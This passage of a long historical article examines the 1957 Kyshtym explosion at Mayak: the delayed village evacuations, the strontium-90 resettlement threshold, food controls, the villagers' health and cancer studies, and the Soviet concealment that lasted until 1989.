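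|---|---|---|---|
| Berdyanish | 35 | 16 | 7 |
| Satlykovo | 26 | 7 | 5 |
| Galikaeva | 15 | 11 | 3 |
| Russkaya Karabolka | 2.2 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Yugo-Konevo | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The readings are rough. Radioactive decay would have lowered the dose rate by only about 4 per cent between 16 and 20 October, yet the reading at Berdyanish fell by more than half. Dosimetrists may have measured at different spots, or wind and rain may have shifted the dust. But the gap between the three villages with the highest readings and the others is too large to explain this way.

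On 2 October a Minsredmash commission approved an emergency programme that included moving the people of Berdyanish, Satlykovo and Galikaeva. According to *Determination of the actual term of relocation* (Tryapitsyna and Kravtsova, 2025), the same commission was investigating the cause of the explosion. The evacuation began about a week after the explosion and took about another week. Evacuation teams made the residents wash and change their clothes, destroyed the houses, and slaughtered the livestock and buried it on the spot. The Soviet government confirmed the decision on 12 November, when the villages were already empty.

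The average dose in the three villages was about 520 mSv, or about 50 mSv a day over ten days. That daily dose is more than twice today's average annual limit for radiation workers. Some of the dose came from the passing cloud, before anyone could have left. But by the end of 30 September, Mayak had moved its own soldiers and prisoners to clean ground, and its managers had readings for the villages.

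Specialists at the radiation medicine centre in Chelyabinsk, which has followed the villagers' health since the accident, attribute the delay to the difficulty of providing basic living conditions elsewhere. That is a better reason for not building new homes within a week than for leaving about a thousand people in Berdyanish and its neighbours, since schools or barracks outside the Trace could have sheltered them temporarily.

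This evacuation was late, but it probably prevented severe illness. According to the readings, someone who stayed outdoors in Berdyanish for the first month would have been exposed to about 500 R. Time spent indoors would have reduced that considerably, but many residents could still have developed acute radiation sickness. Kiselev and colleagues credit the evacuation with preventing it.

The officials also made the opposite mistake in October, when they decided to move Kirpichiki, a village of about 160 people where the contamination later turned out to be fairly low. Tryapitsyna and Kravtsova found that only about one resident in eleven left that year, and the rest followed in 1958. The average dose there was about 5 mSv.

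### From the first map to the last village

Outside the worst-affected villages, officials needed to know where the strontium-90 had fallen, and finding out took much longer than measuring gamma rays. Survey teams took soil samples up to 350 kilometres from Mayak between 10 and 20 October, and others covered the area by road in November and December. The first contamination map was ready on 25 January 1958, almost four months after the explosion. An air survey in February added detail.

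The table combines the decisions listed by Tryapitsyna and Kravtsova with the populations and doses from a widely reproduced list of villages. Removal dates are approximate, and some villages took months to empty.

| Villages | Government or ministry decision | Days from explosion to removal | People | Average dose, mSv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berdyanish, Satlykovo, Galikaeva | 2 October 1957 | 7–17 | 969 | 520 |
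| Kirpichiki | October 1957 | From 7–14, mostly in 1958 | 160 | 5 |
| Russkaya Karabolka | 27 February 1958 | 250 | 458 | 440 |
| Alabuga, Gorny, Igish, Troshkovo, Yugo-Konevo | 27 February 1958 | 250–255 | 3,307 | 120 |
| Boevskoye, Bryukhanovo, Fadino, Gusevo, Maloye Shaburovo, Melnikovo | 26 July 1958 | 330 | 1,517 | 40 |
| Skorinovo | 13 February 1959 | 330 | 170 | 40 |
| Krivosheino | 26 July 1958 | 670 | 372 | 40 |
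| Kazhakul | 13 February 1959 | 670 | 631 | 40 |
| Tygish, Chetyrkino, Klyukino | Not listed | 670 | 1,065 | 40–42 |

Most of the delay in moving the villages came before the government ordered the moves. It ordered the removal of Russkaya Karabolka 151 days after the accident, and the residents left about 100 days later. It ordered the July 1958 removals 300 days after the accident, and several of those villages were largely empty a month later. Skorinovo's residents left about six months before the formal decision. Officials had also meant to move Kazhakul in 1958, but they could not find enough housing and postponed the move until 1959.

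After each government decision, Minsredmash issued its own order, usually within two and a half weeks, so the ministry that had made the removals necessary also carried them out. *Assessment of the duration of resettlement measures* (2025), by Tryapitsyna and Kravtsova, compares these removals with those on the Techa. It treats a village as being resettled once more than 100 people per 1,000 leave in a year, or 150 in a small village, after allowing for births and deaths. By this measure, the planned removals from the Trace took an average of 1.4 years from the decision to the last departure, against 3.6 years on the Techa. The study counts in whole calendar years, so the averages are coarse, but the difference is large. The ministry had learned something from the Techa, or at least had more reason to hurry.

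### How many villages, and how many people?

Published totals for the villages differ mostly because of names. The 2025 list has 20 villages in Chelyabinsk province, and there were three more in neighbouring Sverdlovsk province. The total of 23 matches the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority's *The Kyshtym accident, 29th September 1957* (2007). Counting Troshkovo and Maloye Troshkovo as one village, or leaving out Kirpichiki, gives 22.

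The older list also includes a "Metlino" whose residents left after 670 days. This is almost certainly the new Metlino, the village beside Lake Kazhakul that the 2025 study calls Kazhakul. Some families from the Techa therefore had to move a second time.

Brown writes that soldiers resettled only four more villages by the end of 1958. This is too low, since nine villages emptied completely that year and five others began to empty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* repeats Western accounts that thirty villages vanished from the maps, which is too high unless the count includes villages on the Techa.

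The number of people evacuated is less certain. The populations in the table add up to 8,649, while Johnston gives 10,180 after 18 months and the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority gives 10,700 after 22 months. Another common set of figures has 1,100 people leaving in the first two weeks, 2,280 after 250 days and 8,300 later, a total of 11,680. The 8,300 may be a misprint for 7,300, which would bring the total to 10,680, very close to the Norwegian figure.

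The middle group's total of 2,280 is lower than the village list implies. Yugo-Konevo alone had 2,045 inhabitants on that list, which leaves only 235 people for the other villages moved at about the same time, yet those villages had more than 1,700. The lists may use populations from different years, or count only people whom the authorities formally rehoused. An overall total of about 10,000 is reasonable, but a more exact figure would not be.

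Sources disagree even on how many people left in the emergency evacuation. Johnston gives about 600, others give 1,100 from three villages, and Kiselev and colleagues give about 1,500 from four. The list has 969 people in the three worst-affected villages, or 1,129 if Kirpichiki is included. The usual figure of 1,100 may therefore include Kirpichiki, even though most of its people had not yet left.

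### The line at two curies

In the planned removals, officials chose whom to move based on the strontium-90 density where they lived. The mapped boundary of the Trace was 0.1 Ci/km², twice the level that fallout from bomb tests had already left everywhere. The area inside it covered 23,000 square kilometres and had 217 settlements with about 270,000 inhabitants. But the state officially treated land as contaminated, and its inhabitants as entitled to protection, only at 2 Ci/km² or more. That land covered 1,000 square kilometres and had 12,700 inhabitants, according to Kiselev and colleagues.

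It is not clear who chose the figure of 2 Ci/km². Kiselev and colleagues do not say who proposed it or whether anyone argued for another number. The most likely source is a special governmental commission they mention, which had members from Minsredmash, the health and agriculture ministries and the two provincial governments. If the commission did decide, Minsredmash had to deal with other ministries on this question, which still depended heavily on Mayak for measurements.

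Officials seem to have reached the figure in steps. The villages evacuated after 250 days had more than 4 Ci/km², and those evacuated later had more than 2. (Tryapitsyna and Kravtsova reverse the two limits, but the doses suggest that the more contaminated villages went first.) Some of the most contaminated villages were therefore on the evacuation list before the lower limit came into use.

The line was based on the risk from food. Kiselev and colleagues write that people living above 2 Ci/km² could have exceeded the limit on internal dose in the first year. Soviet hygienists considered 740 becquerels of strontium-90 permissible in a skeleton. From this they derived a permissible intake of 52,000 becquerels a year, and from that the limits for each food.

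This reasoning can be checked against later estimates of what villagers ate. At 1 Ci/km², the average person took in about 7,500 becquerels of strontium-90 by the end of October 1958. At 2 Ci/km², intake would have been about 15,000 becquerels, less than a third of the yearly limit. An average person would have reached the limit only at about 7 Ci/km². The line therefore left a margin for people who ate more contaminated food than their neighbours.

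The authorities monitored five villages just outside the evacuated area, where contamination was 0.7–2.0 Ci/km². Autopsies there found an average of about 1,000 becquerels of strontium-90 in the body in 1960, falling to 500 by 1975. The 1960 average was above the permissible 740 becquerels, although the villages were officially safe and intake was well below the limit of 52,000 becquerels a year. If these figures are right, the intake limit was too loose to keep people within the body limit from which the hygienists had derived it.

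The people who stayed were not necessarily in great danger. The Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority puts the total dose from living for thirty years at 1 Ci/km² at 12 mSv, with 25 mSv to the red bone marrow and 80 mSv to the bone. At the official limit of 2 Ci/km², the total dose would be twice as high, 24 mSv over thirty years. That is less than 1 mSv a year, while natural radiation usually gives people about 2 mSv a year. The limit was defensible as a long-term rule for where people could live, and the worse failure was how long people above it had to wait to be evacuated.

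Cost may also have limited the evacuations. Brown writes that officials planned to resettle more villages but found rebuilding them expensive, so they had monitors buy up and destroy contaminated produce instead. Two months before the explosion, the same ministry had given up on moving the lower Techa villages, partly because of the cost.

### What the delay cost Russkaya Karabolka

The effect of late evacuation is clearest at Russkaya Karabolka. Its gamma reading on 30 September was one-sixteenth of that at Berdyanish, but its residents received an average dose of 440 mSv, about 85 per cent of the dose in Berdyanish, because they stayed for about 250 days.

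If doses in the first two weeks were proportional to the readings of 30 September, people in Russkaya Karabolka would have received about 30 mSv by the time Berdyanish was empty. The later readings suggest an even lower dose. By this rough estimate, moving the villagers in October 1957 would have prevented more than nine-tenths of their dose.

Much of the 440 mSv probably came from contaminated food and dust. Corrected for decay, the gamma readings add up to only about 40 R over 250 days for a person who never went indoors, and perhaps half that for someone who slept in a house. The plant's specialists had reason to look beyond these readings, because they knew from the Techa how strontium-90 builds up in people who eat and drink it. An official who looked only at the gamma readings could have concluded in October that the village was tolerable.

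Later removals did less good. The Chelyabinsk specialists now consider them unjustified in terms of radiation, because the residents had already received virtually the whole dose and the move sharply worsened their living conditions. The claim about the dose is largely true of gamma radiation, which faded within two years, but less true of strontium-90. By the end of July 1959, when the last villages were moving, people at a given contamination density had taken in only about a third of the strontium-90 they would take in by 1980. Removal therefore still spared their bones and marrow some radiation, but near the official line this was at most a few tens of millisieverts to the marrow. The residents might have disagreed with the officials about whether that was worth losing a house and a farm, but nobody gave them the information they needed to judge.

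### Why food control failed

For people who stayed in the Trace, food soon became the main problem. According to the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority, radioactivity in farm produce rose by a factor of 10 to 1,000 at the edges of the Trace and by up to 100,000 near the explosion. Farm animals began to develop acute radiation sickness after 9–12 days, and some died. Grain lay in the open or in poorly covered stores when the cloud passed, so in the first months people took in radioactivity mainly through bread. Later, cows ate contaminated grass, and milk became more important. About 270 days after the explosion, the dose from inside the body overtook the dose from outside.

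Inspectors began checking food in autumn 1957, but only one laboratory in Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk provinces could measure radioactive substances in food, and it belonged to Mayak. The region had few trained staff and no radiological service. Inspectors also had no contamination limits to apply until 7 May 1958, when the authorities approved temporary ones. That was 220 days after the explosion, and villagers had already eaten much of the harvest.

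Those limits came far too late for the worst-contaminated villages. People there took in an estimated 50,000 becquerels of strontium-90, presumably almost all of it before they left in October. Within a week or two, they had taken in nearly the whole yearly allowance that the authorities set the following May. They also took in about 6 million becquerels of cerium-144, which persists much less in bone than strontium but irradiates the gut as it passes through.

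In the first two years, inspectors withdrew about 130 tonnes of crops, 240 of potatoes, 100 of meat and 70 of milk. These 540 tonnes were only 2–3 per cent of a year's food and fodder in the households of the Trace. The Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority reports that officials destroyed more than 10,000 tonnes of produce between 1957 and 1959, which would be roughly half of those households' annual supply. The larger figure may include crops that workers buried in the evacuated villages, or harvests from state and collective farms. If it is right, much of the destruction must have taken place outside the ordinary inspection of families' food.

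Measurement improved quickly once the government paid for it. Kiselev and colleagues report that more than ten laboratories were working by the end of 1958 and carried out over 100,000 analyses in 1958 and 1959. The Norwegian authority describes the new limits on strontium-90 as the first meant to protect the public from dangerous radioactivity in food. Both mattered for the people who stayed, but they came after the period of highest intake.

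The most effective food measure came in 1963, when the government merged small farms into large ones that specialised in meat. The new farms stopped growing grain for food and produced less milk. Strontium-90 fell to between a third and a quarter of its earlier level in milk, and to between a half and a seventh in meat. By then, people in the Trace had taken in about 60 per cent of the strontium-90 they would take in between 1957 and 1980.

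### Closing the land

In 1958 the authorities took 59,000 hectares of Chelyabinsk province and 47,000 of Sverdlovsk province out of farming. They also set up a sanitary protection zone of 700 square kilometres, banned people from living or working there, and posted police. Kiselev and colleagues put the zone's boundary at 4 Ci/km². The government of the Russian republic formally established a zone in 1959, after most of the people had left.

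The zone had the same weakness as the bans along the Techa. Villagers kept grazing animals and cutting hay there because they had too little clean pasture and no official information about the contamination. Police could keep people out of empty villages more easily than out of hundreds of square kilometres of meadow.

Farm workers ploughed about 20,000 hectares to bury the contamination and keep the wind from spreading it. On more than 6,000 of these hectares they buried the top layer more than 50 centimetres deep, below the roots of many crops. According to the Norwegian authority, such methods, together with fertilisers and less absorbent crops, reduced plants' uptake of strontium-90 by a factor of 5 to 15. The Chelyabinsk specialists judge the ploughing ineffective against dust, because wind-blown dust was a serious problem only near Mayak and only in 1957 and 1958. Both assessments may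 be right, since the first concerns uptake by plants and the second concerns dust.

Most of the land returned to farming between 1961 and 1978. In 1968, the most contaminated part, nearest to Mayak, became the East Urals nature reserve, where only scientific work is allowed. About 180 square kilometres were still closed in 2007.

### Burying the harvest

Brown counts 87 villages under the fallout. The villagers heard the explosion and saw what she calls a "gray rain", but carried on with the harvest. The next day, in her account, soldiers in protective suits told the farmers to bury their crops in pits. Men, women and children did the work with bare hands and often bare feet. Monitors then measured fields, houses, animals and people, and found 40–50 microroentgens a second (about 0.16 R an hour) at the children's bellies.

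As on the Techa, nobody told the villagers the reason for the evacuation and food controls, and the authorities soon had a cover story for the strange light in the sky. Families who did not know the dust was dangerous had no reason to wash it off their children's feet or throw away potatoes that looked good.

*Kyshtym*, by Füglister, a campaigner who has worked with Mayak's victims, describes a similar case at the two Karabolkas. According to an eyewitness, whole school classes from Tatarskaya Karabolka had to clean up the neighbouring Russkaya Karabolka after its people had left. The children had no protective suits or dust masks. Füglister got this testimony second-hand, but it fits Brown's account of children working in the fields.

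Tatarskaya Karabolka is not on the list of villages that the authorities ordered to move. The names make the difference look ethnic, since "Russkaya" means Russian and "Tatarskaya" means Tatar. Füglister mentions discrimination against Tatars and Bashkirs, who were among Mayak's main victims, as one source of the survivors' bitterness.

The official limit of 2 Ci/km² could also explain why one Karabolka was moved and the other was not. Johnston describes the land above that limit as only 4.5–6 kilometres wide, so one village could fall inside it and its neighbour outside. Deciding between the explanations would require the strontium-90 density measured in Tatarskaya Karabolka in 1957 and 1958. A density below the limit would mean the village stayed under the same rule as everyone else, while a density above it would mean somebody made an exception.

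Some people above the line may have stayed. Kiselev and colleagues count 12,700 people on land with at least 2 Ci/km², about 2,000 more than the Norwegian total for those who moved. But the totals are so inconsistent that the gap may just be a difference in counting. Sending children from one village to clean another was wrong whether or not their own village should have been moved.

### Claims for compensation

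In 1993 Russia passed a law on assistance to people exposed by the 1957 accident and by the dumping in the Techa. Füglister's claim that Russia refuses to recognise the survivors and their families as victims or to honour their claims is therefore too sweeping. The law did not end the dispute over who should receive compensation and how much. Brown reports that villagers whom the state never resettled have been suing the government since the early 2000s, with little success, over what they believe are higher rates of disease, birth defects and cancer.

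Such a claim is hard to prove. Later studies attribute only about one in fifty solid cancers among the exposed villagers to the radiation, and no test can show which ones. A villager's best evidence would be a record of where they had lived, what they had eaten and what work they had done in the fields. The state kept some residence records, which researchers have since used to estimate individual doses. But the children who buried the harvest worked without dosimeters, so any estimate of their dose from that work must rely largely on what they remember.

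## What the health studies found

Doctors began examining villagers from the Trace within days of the explosion, and researchers in Chelyabinsk still follow them. The largest study of deaths covered 21,427 villagers over 50 years. The researchers estimated that radiation caused about 26 of the 1,039 deaths from solid cancer (any cancer except those of the blood and lymph). The study left out the soldiers and prisoners under the cloud at Mayak, who received far higher doses.

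### Examinations without an explanation

The medical follow-up began on the Techa River in summer 1951, when teams from MSO-71, the plant's medical unit, examined the people of Metlino. *Analysis of Chronic Radiation Sickness Cases* (Kossenko, Akleyev and colleagues, 1994), a reassessment by the institute that inherited the files, describes their methods. The doctors had no information on radiation levels, so they asked patients how far they lived from the river, whether they drank from it, bathed in it or ate its fish, and whether it flooded their vegetable gardens. The villagers did not know why the doctors were asking, and often described their symptoms poorly.

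To keep the secret, doctors recorded chronic radiation sickness as "ABC" (which stood for a vague syndrome of weakness and nervous symptoms), "specific injury" or "st. I". The clinic's staff knew what these terms meant, but a village doctor who later treated the same patient would not have.

After the explosion, doctors treated the people of the Trace in the same way. A clinic in Chelyabinsk took over the follow-up. It now belongs to the Urals Research Center for Radiation Medicine, formerly Branch No. 4 of the Institute of Biophysics. The centre's staff drew their first general conclusions about the accident in 1975 but could not publish them openly until 1990.

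### Radiation sickness at Mayak but not in the villages

Doctors from Mayak's hospital examined the people of Berdyanish, Satlykovo and Galikaeva in the first days and weeks. Within ten months, specialists from the Chelyabinsk clinic had examined another 2,055 people from seven other villages. They found no acute radiation sickness, but the villagers had fewer white blood cells and platelets on average than unexposed people. When doctors re-examined 491 people from the three worst-affected villages one to two years after the accident, their average counts matched those of the control group.

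Brown reports that several dozen people with radiation poisoning went to the local hospital, which is compatible with this. The soldiers at the barracks received an average of about 1 Gy within hours, enough to make some of them ill. The worst-affected villagers received about half that over a week or more, which can temporarily lower blood counts without making people obviously ill.

The doctors also found no chronic radiation sickness in the villages, but this is weaker evidence. After 1956 visiting doctors could no longer make that diagnosis and had to send suspected cases to a specialised clinic. The doctors also examined only 2,055 people, about a fifth of those the state eventually moved.

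Later surveys found little difference in general health between exposed and unexposed people. In 1967–1969 doctors compared 12,372 residents of the Trace with 12,723 unexposed people and found no excess of disease. Between 1958 and 1989, infant mortality was 52 per 1,000 on land with 0.1–1 Ci/km² of strontium-90 and 57 per 1,000 among unexposed families. These results are reassuring about the lightly contaminated villages but are weak evidence about the few hundred people with the highest doses.

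### Chronic radiation syndrome and the 66 cases

Guskova and Baisogolov, the plant doctors who had treated the irradiated prisoners in 1951, introduced the term "chronic radiation sickness" for an illness that develops over months or years of exposure, with low blood counts, fatigue, and nerve and circulatory problems. The illness is now often called chronic radiation syndrome. Doctors diagnosed it in 1,596 Mayak workers. In a representative group of these workers, total external doses ranged from 1 to more than 9 Gy. Most patients' blood counts returned to normal within five to ten years.

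The diagnosis of chronic radiation sickness was much less certain in the Techa villages. By 1956 doctors had diagnosed 1,159 cases there, about one in four of the people they examined, and nearly two-thirds of those examined at Metlino. But none of the syndrome's symptoms is unique to it. Brucellosis, a cattle disease that officials had once considered using as a cover story, was common in these villages and also causes fatigue and a low white-cell count. In the winter of 1956–1957 specialists in Moscow even diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in a woman who lived about 700 kilometres downstream. Later estimates suggest that her dose was at most 10–20 mSv above natural background.

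Between 1959 and 1964 a commission reviewed the diagnoses using better dose estimates and rejected many of them, including 128 along the Iset. Kossenko and colleagues confirmed 940 cases from the surviving records, but only 238 of those patients had no other disease at the time of diagnosis that doctors could have mistaken for the syndrome. Of the rest, 149 had brucellosis. Some villagers near the outfall probably did have radiation injuries, but 940 is likely too high. Standring and colleagues note that scientists elsewhere largely disagreed on which symptoms the syndrome includes.

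The workers and the Techa villagers account for far more cases of chronic radiation syndrome than the area closest to the 1957 explosion. *Chronic radiation syndrome among residents of the Techa riverside villages* (2012) names those two groups as the ones in which doctors have mainly seen the condition. Popular accounts of the explosion, citing a 2001 handbook on radiation accidents by Gusev, Guskova and Mettler, often mention 66 cases in the area closest to it and wrongly describe them as the main source of knowledge about the syndrome.

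The 66 cases probably did not result from the explosion either, because the doctors who examined people from the Trace reported no such cases. They may be the Techa diagnoses that a stricter review upheld, but this is a guess. The only cases clearly linked to the explosion are the few that doctors registered among clean-up workers in Ozyorsk.

### How researchers reconstructed the doses

Nobody in the villages wore a dosimeter, so researchers estimated doses from ground contamination. They began with the strontium-90 density in 83 settlements, which ranged from 0.1 to 650 Ci/km². Because the cloud carried roughly the same mixture of substances everywhere, they could infer from the strontium how much cerium, zirconium and other material had fallen. They then used these amounts to calculate the gamma dose, allowing for time spent indoors.

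To estimate the dose from food, researchers worked out how much of each substance a person would take in at 1 Ci/km² and multiplied this by the density in the village. They then used residence records to add up each person's dose in every place where he or she had lived:

dose = sum over all places of (strontium-90 density × dose per unit of density during the stay)

The calculation relies on decades of radioecology, the study of how radioactive substances move through soil, plants, animals and people. Between 1958 and 2011 the Chelyabinsk centre collected results from 6,812 samples of soil, 3,840 of grass and 6,840 of milk. It also measured bone from people who had died. On land contaminated at 1 Ci/km², the average intake of strontium-90 fell from about 5,500 becquerels in the year to October 1959 to 135 in 2011. This was a fortyfold drop, whereas radioactive decay alone would have reduced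 intake by a factor of about 3.5. Much of the rest came from strontium sinking deeper into the soil and from changes in farming. Soviet scientists published some radioecological research on the Trace without naming the accident, and Medvedev later used such papers as evidence that it had happened.

People in the study received an average radiation dose of 28 milligrays (mGy) to the stomach and 78 mGy to the bone marrow. The highest doses were 600 mGy to the stomach and 1,900 mGy to the marrow. Marrow received more because the body stores strontium in bone, much as it stores calcium. The researchers used the stomach dose to study solid cancers because most other soft organs received a similar amount.

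Individual dose estimates are uncertain by a factor of about 2.7. For a person with an estimated dose of 28 mGy, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true dose was between 10 and 76 mGy.

In 2023 Shishkina and colleagues published a better account of this uncertainty, covering 48,036 people from the Techa and the Trace. Their program calculates 1,500 possible dose histories for each person. It separates errors that affect one person, such as those caused by an unusual diet, from errors that a whole village shares. If the strontium measurement for a village is too low, everyone's estimated dose there is too low, and studying more residents does not correct this. The average uncertainty factor was 2.3 for soft tissue and 2.9 for marrow.

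### Cancer deaths among the villagers

The 21,427 members of the cohort came from 19 resettled villages and 14 others near the head of the Trace, all in Chelyabinsk province. Researchers followed them from 1957 to 2006 and compared members with higher and lower doses, allowing for age, sex, ethnicity, evacuation and calendar period. They measured the effect of radiation as excess relative risk (ERR), the proportion by which exposure raises the normal death rate:

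death rate = normal rate × (1 + ERR)

An ERR of 0.5 means a death rate 50 per cent above normal. The study's estimate was an ERR of 0.067 per 100 mGy (95 per cent confidence interval 0.006 to 0.141), assuming that radiation takes at least ten years to cause a fatal cancer. With a minimum of five years, the estimate is 0.057.

Multiplying the result by the average dose gives a check on the number of deaths:

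- ERR at the average dose = 0.067 × 28/100 ≈ 0.019
- share of cancer deaths due to radiation = 0.019/1.019 ≈ 1.8 per cent
- number of deaths = 1.8 per cent of 1,039 ≈ 19

The researchers' own estimate is 26 deaths, or 2.5 per cent. It is probably higher than the simple estimate because they added up the risk at each person's dose and age instead of using one average, but the order of magnitude is the same. With the simple method, the two ends of the confidence interval give about 2 and 40 deaths.

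Such a small effect is hard to detect. Chance would make a total of about 1,039 deaths vary by around 32 in either direction, which is more than the estimated effect. In an earlier analysis, 14,589 people from the Trace had a higher death rate from solid cancer by 1987 than unexposed people in the same districts. But the rate did not clearly rise with dose, so something other than radiation could have caused the difference.

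The later study found that risk rose with dose, but the increase came entirely from the people with the highest doses. A curve in which risk rises with the square of the dose fits the data equally well and gives an excess relative risk (ERR) of only 0.013 at 100 mGy, about a fifth of the straight-line estimate. The figure of 26 deaths therefore depends on assuming that risk rises in a straight line with dose.

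By the end of 2006, researchers did not know whether 16 per cent of the cohort were alive or dead, and another 19 per cent had moved out of the area the study covered. These gaps mainly lower the count of deaths if the missing people had doses and cancer rates similar to everyone else's, but they could also distort the estimated relationship between dose and cancer risk if people with high doses were more likely to leave.

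### Later results on cancer

A study of new cancer cases had a similar result. *East Ural Radioactive Trace* (Silkin and Krestinina, 2022) updated the analysis of deaths with revised doses and eight more years of records.

| Analysis of the Trace cohort | People | Solid cancers or cancer deaths | ERR per 100 mGy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 1957–2006 | 21,427 | 1,039 | 0.067 (95% interval 0.006–0.141) |
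| New cases, 1957–2009 | 21,394 | 1,426 | 0.049 (90% interval 0.003–0.10) |
| Deaths, 1957–2014 | 21,384 | 1,294 | 0.05 (95% interval 0.002–0.11) |

The researchers attributed 27 of the 1,426 new cases, or 1.9 per cent, to radiation. Among people with stomach doses above 250 mGy, the share was more than 17 per cent, but only 6 per cent of the cohort received 100 mGy or more.

The 2022 update included 2,055 people who had lived on the Techa before the explosion and received a dose there as well. When Silkin and Krestinina excluded them, the result was no longer statistically significant. The evidence for a link between dose and cancer deaths on the Trace therefore depends partly on people whom Mayak had already irradiated through the river. Removing a tenth of the cohort, including people with extra exposure, also makes any effect harder to detect, so the loss of significance does not prove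 that the explosion caused no cancer.

Studies of other exposed populations provide better evidence that the estimate is reasonable. Solid-cancer mortality on the Techa gives an ERR of 0.061 per 100 mGy, and studies of the Japanese atomic-bomb survivors give about 0.047. In *Radioepidemiological studies in the Urals* (2021), Akleyev, the director of the Chelyabinsk centre, concludes that slow exposure is as dangerous as a sudden dose of the same size, and that international recommendations therefore underestimate the risk from chronic exposure by a factor of two. The solid-cancer data cannot settle this, because half the Japanese figure, about 0.024, also lies well inside the confidence intervals for both the Trace and the Techa.

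Leukaemia should be the clearest sign of strontium exposure, because it begins in the marrow. In the first 30 years, however, the leukaemia death rate on the Trace did not differ from that of unexposed people. By 2009 doctors had recorded 37 cases, but 12 were a chronic lymphatic type that researchers usually analyse separately, and the remaining 25 are too few for a precise estimate. On the Techa, where marrow doses were much higher, researchers attribute about 60 per cent of deaths from the other types of leukaemia to radiation.

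*Incidence and Mortality of Solid Cancers in People Exposed In Utero* (Akleyev, Deltour and colleagues, 2016) reports on 16,821 children of women who had worked at Mayak or lived along the Techa. The researchers found no strong evidence that exposure before birth increased solid cancers. The oldest were not yet 60 when follow-up ended, and more than a third of the group had left the area or dropped out of the records, so later cancers could still change the result. The study covers some exposure from the 1957 fallout, but it is not a study of children from the Trace.

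### How many people did the explosion kill?

No medical study or hospital record is known to support the claim, common in popular accounts, that at least 200 people died of radiation sickness, and the figure's origin is unclear. It is also hard to reconcile with the doses. Without intensive treatment, about 4 Gy kills roughly half the people who receive it, and the soldiers and prisoners averaged about 1 Gy. Two hundred rapid deaths would have required several hundred people to receive about four times that average. The records could have missed a few deaths, but 200 is very unlikely.

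Another common figure, 49 to 55 cancer deaths, refers to people exposed along the Techa River. The lower number probably comes from results reported by Standring and colleagues. Researchers linked about 3 per cent of 969 solid-cancer deaths (29) and 40 per cent of 50 leukaemia deaths (20) to radiation, a total of 49. Nearly all the waste that exposed these people entered the river years before the explosion.

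The explosion could still have caused hundreds of later cancer deaths. The people under the cloud at Mayak received a collective dose of roughly 4,600 person-grays, compared with only about 600 for the 21,427 villagers in the cohort. Radiation protection specialists commonly assume a fatal cancer risk of about 5 per cent per sievert, which would mean about 230 eventual deaths among the people at Mayak. The real number could easily be half or twice that, because their doses are reconstructions and the 5 per cent is an average for people of all ages.

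Standring and colleagues quote older dose estimates that total 5,800 person-sieverts for everyone who lived on the Trace, including those who later moved. The same rule gives about 290 cancer deaths among these 270,000 people, too few for any study of death records to detect among the roughly 40,000 who would die of cancer anyway. This figure is less reliable because the older dose estimates may be too high and because it assumes that risk is proportional to dose even at very small doses.

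Of the missing studies, one of the soldiers and prisoners would be the most useful. They were a much smaller group than the villagers, but their average dose was about thirty times as high, so an effect of radiation should have been much easier to see. Nobody is known to have tracked their health as a group after the soldiers went home.

### What secrecy cost the science

Secrecy did the most harm in the early years, when researchers could have collected information that is now lost. Doctors on the Techa had to diagnose a radiation illness without knowing the dose. On the Trace, the emergency prevented doctors from forming control groups in time, and most villagers had poor medical records from before the accident. An open system would also have faced these last two problems, but it could have asked outside specialists for help.

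Researchers also depended on the plant for information about what it had released. Mayak's specialists assured Kossenko and colleagues that the waste in the Techa had contained no radioactive iodine, which concentrates in the thyroid. In August 1993 the researchers heard reports that the plant had released iodine and plutonium during normal operation. They concluded they would have to repeat their analysis of thyroid disease once they had reliable data.

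The first openly published doses for the Techa also needed a large correction. In calculations from 1994, only about a quarter of the residents had external doses below 0.1 Gy. That share rose to about 80 per cent after researchers re-examined the old measurements and how radioactivity moved down the river. Outside experts could have challenged the earlier assumptions decades sooner if the data had been open.

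The Chelyabinsk centre kept medical files from 1951 onwards, measured strontium in thousands of people, and continued this work while the accident was secret. Without those records there would be no cohort. Even without the secrecy, 26 extra deaths among 1,039 would have been hard to detect, but openness might have led someone to trace the soldiers while their addresses were still known.

Foreign scientists joined the work in the 1990s. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) describes nearly 30 years of joint projects funded by the European Commission and, from 1994, the US Department of Energy. A group of American and Russian scientists reviewed the American-funded research. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Department of Energy ended its support, and the review group recommended completing and publishing the analyses from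 five unfinished projects.

Scientists from both countries presented their results at a workshop in Vienna in May 2024, including cancer deaths and new cases among people exposed on the Techa and the Trace. In December 2025 Rühm and colleagues wrote that many results of the American-funded projects were still unpublished. Researchers have already merged the Techa and Trace cohorts into one of 47,950 people, and Akleyev plans analyses of about 63,000. A larger group should give more precise estimates for leukaemia and individual types of cancer. But most of the added people and the higher marrow doses come from the Techa, so it will mainly improve knowledge of radiation risk in general, not the count of deaths from the explosion.

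## Three decades of concealment and how outsiders found out

The Soviet government did not publicly admit the explosion until June 1989, almost 32 years after it happened. Rumours reached Western newspapers and the CIA within eight months. By 1980 scientists in Britain and the United States had worked out the place, the rough date and the type of accident, largely from Soviet research papers. Western nuclear officials were slow to believe them, mainly because they thought stored waste could not explode.

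### Polar lights

On the day of the explosion, people in Chelyabinsk province saw unusual bluish-violet colours in the sky. According to Arcadia, a journal of environmental history, the newspaper *Chelyabinsky Rabochy* ran an item about polar lights on 6 October 1957. The story was well chosen, because the Sun was near a record peak of activity that autumn and auroras did appear unusually far south.

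The story could explain a glow in the sky, but not the soldiers, the buried crops or the demolished villages. Thomas Rabl wrote on the Environment & Society Portal in 2012 that everyone nearby could tell there had been a major accident at Mayak. He is probably right, but people could guess that and still not know which food was dangerous.

### What reached the West

In April 1958 the Danish newspaper *Berlingske Tidende* reported that a "catastrophic accident" had forced the Soviet Union to break off its nuclear weapons tests. This story may have had nothing to do with Mayak, since it concerned weapons tests and came through diplomats in Moscow. In 1959 an Austrian newspaper described a serious accident at a Soviet atomic plant. *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (Soran and Stillman, 1982) collected these early reports.

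The CIA had better information. Some of its reports are in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, which contains a file the commission compiled in June 1978.

| CIA report | Date given for the accident | What informants described |
|---|---|---|
| May 1958 | Spring 1958 | An accidental atomic explosion in Chelyabinsk province, with several score dead |
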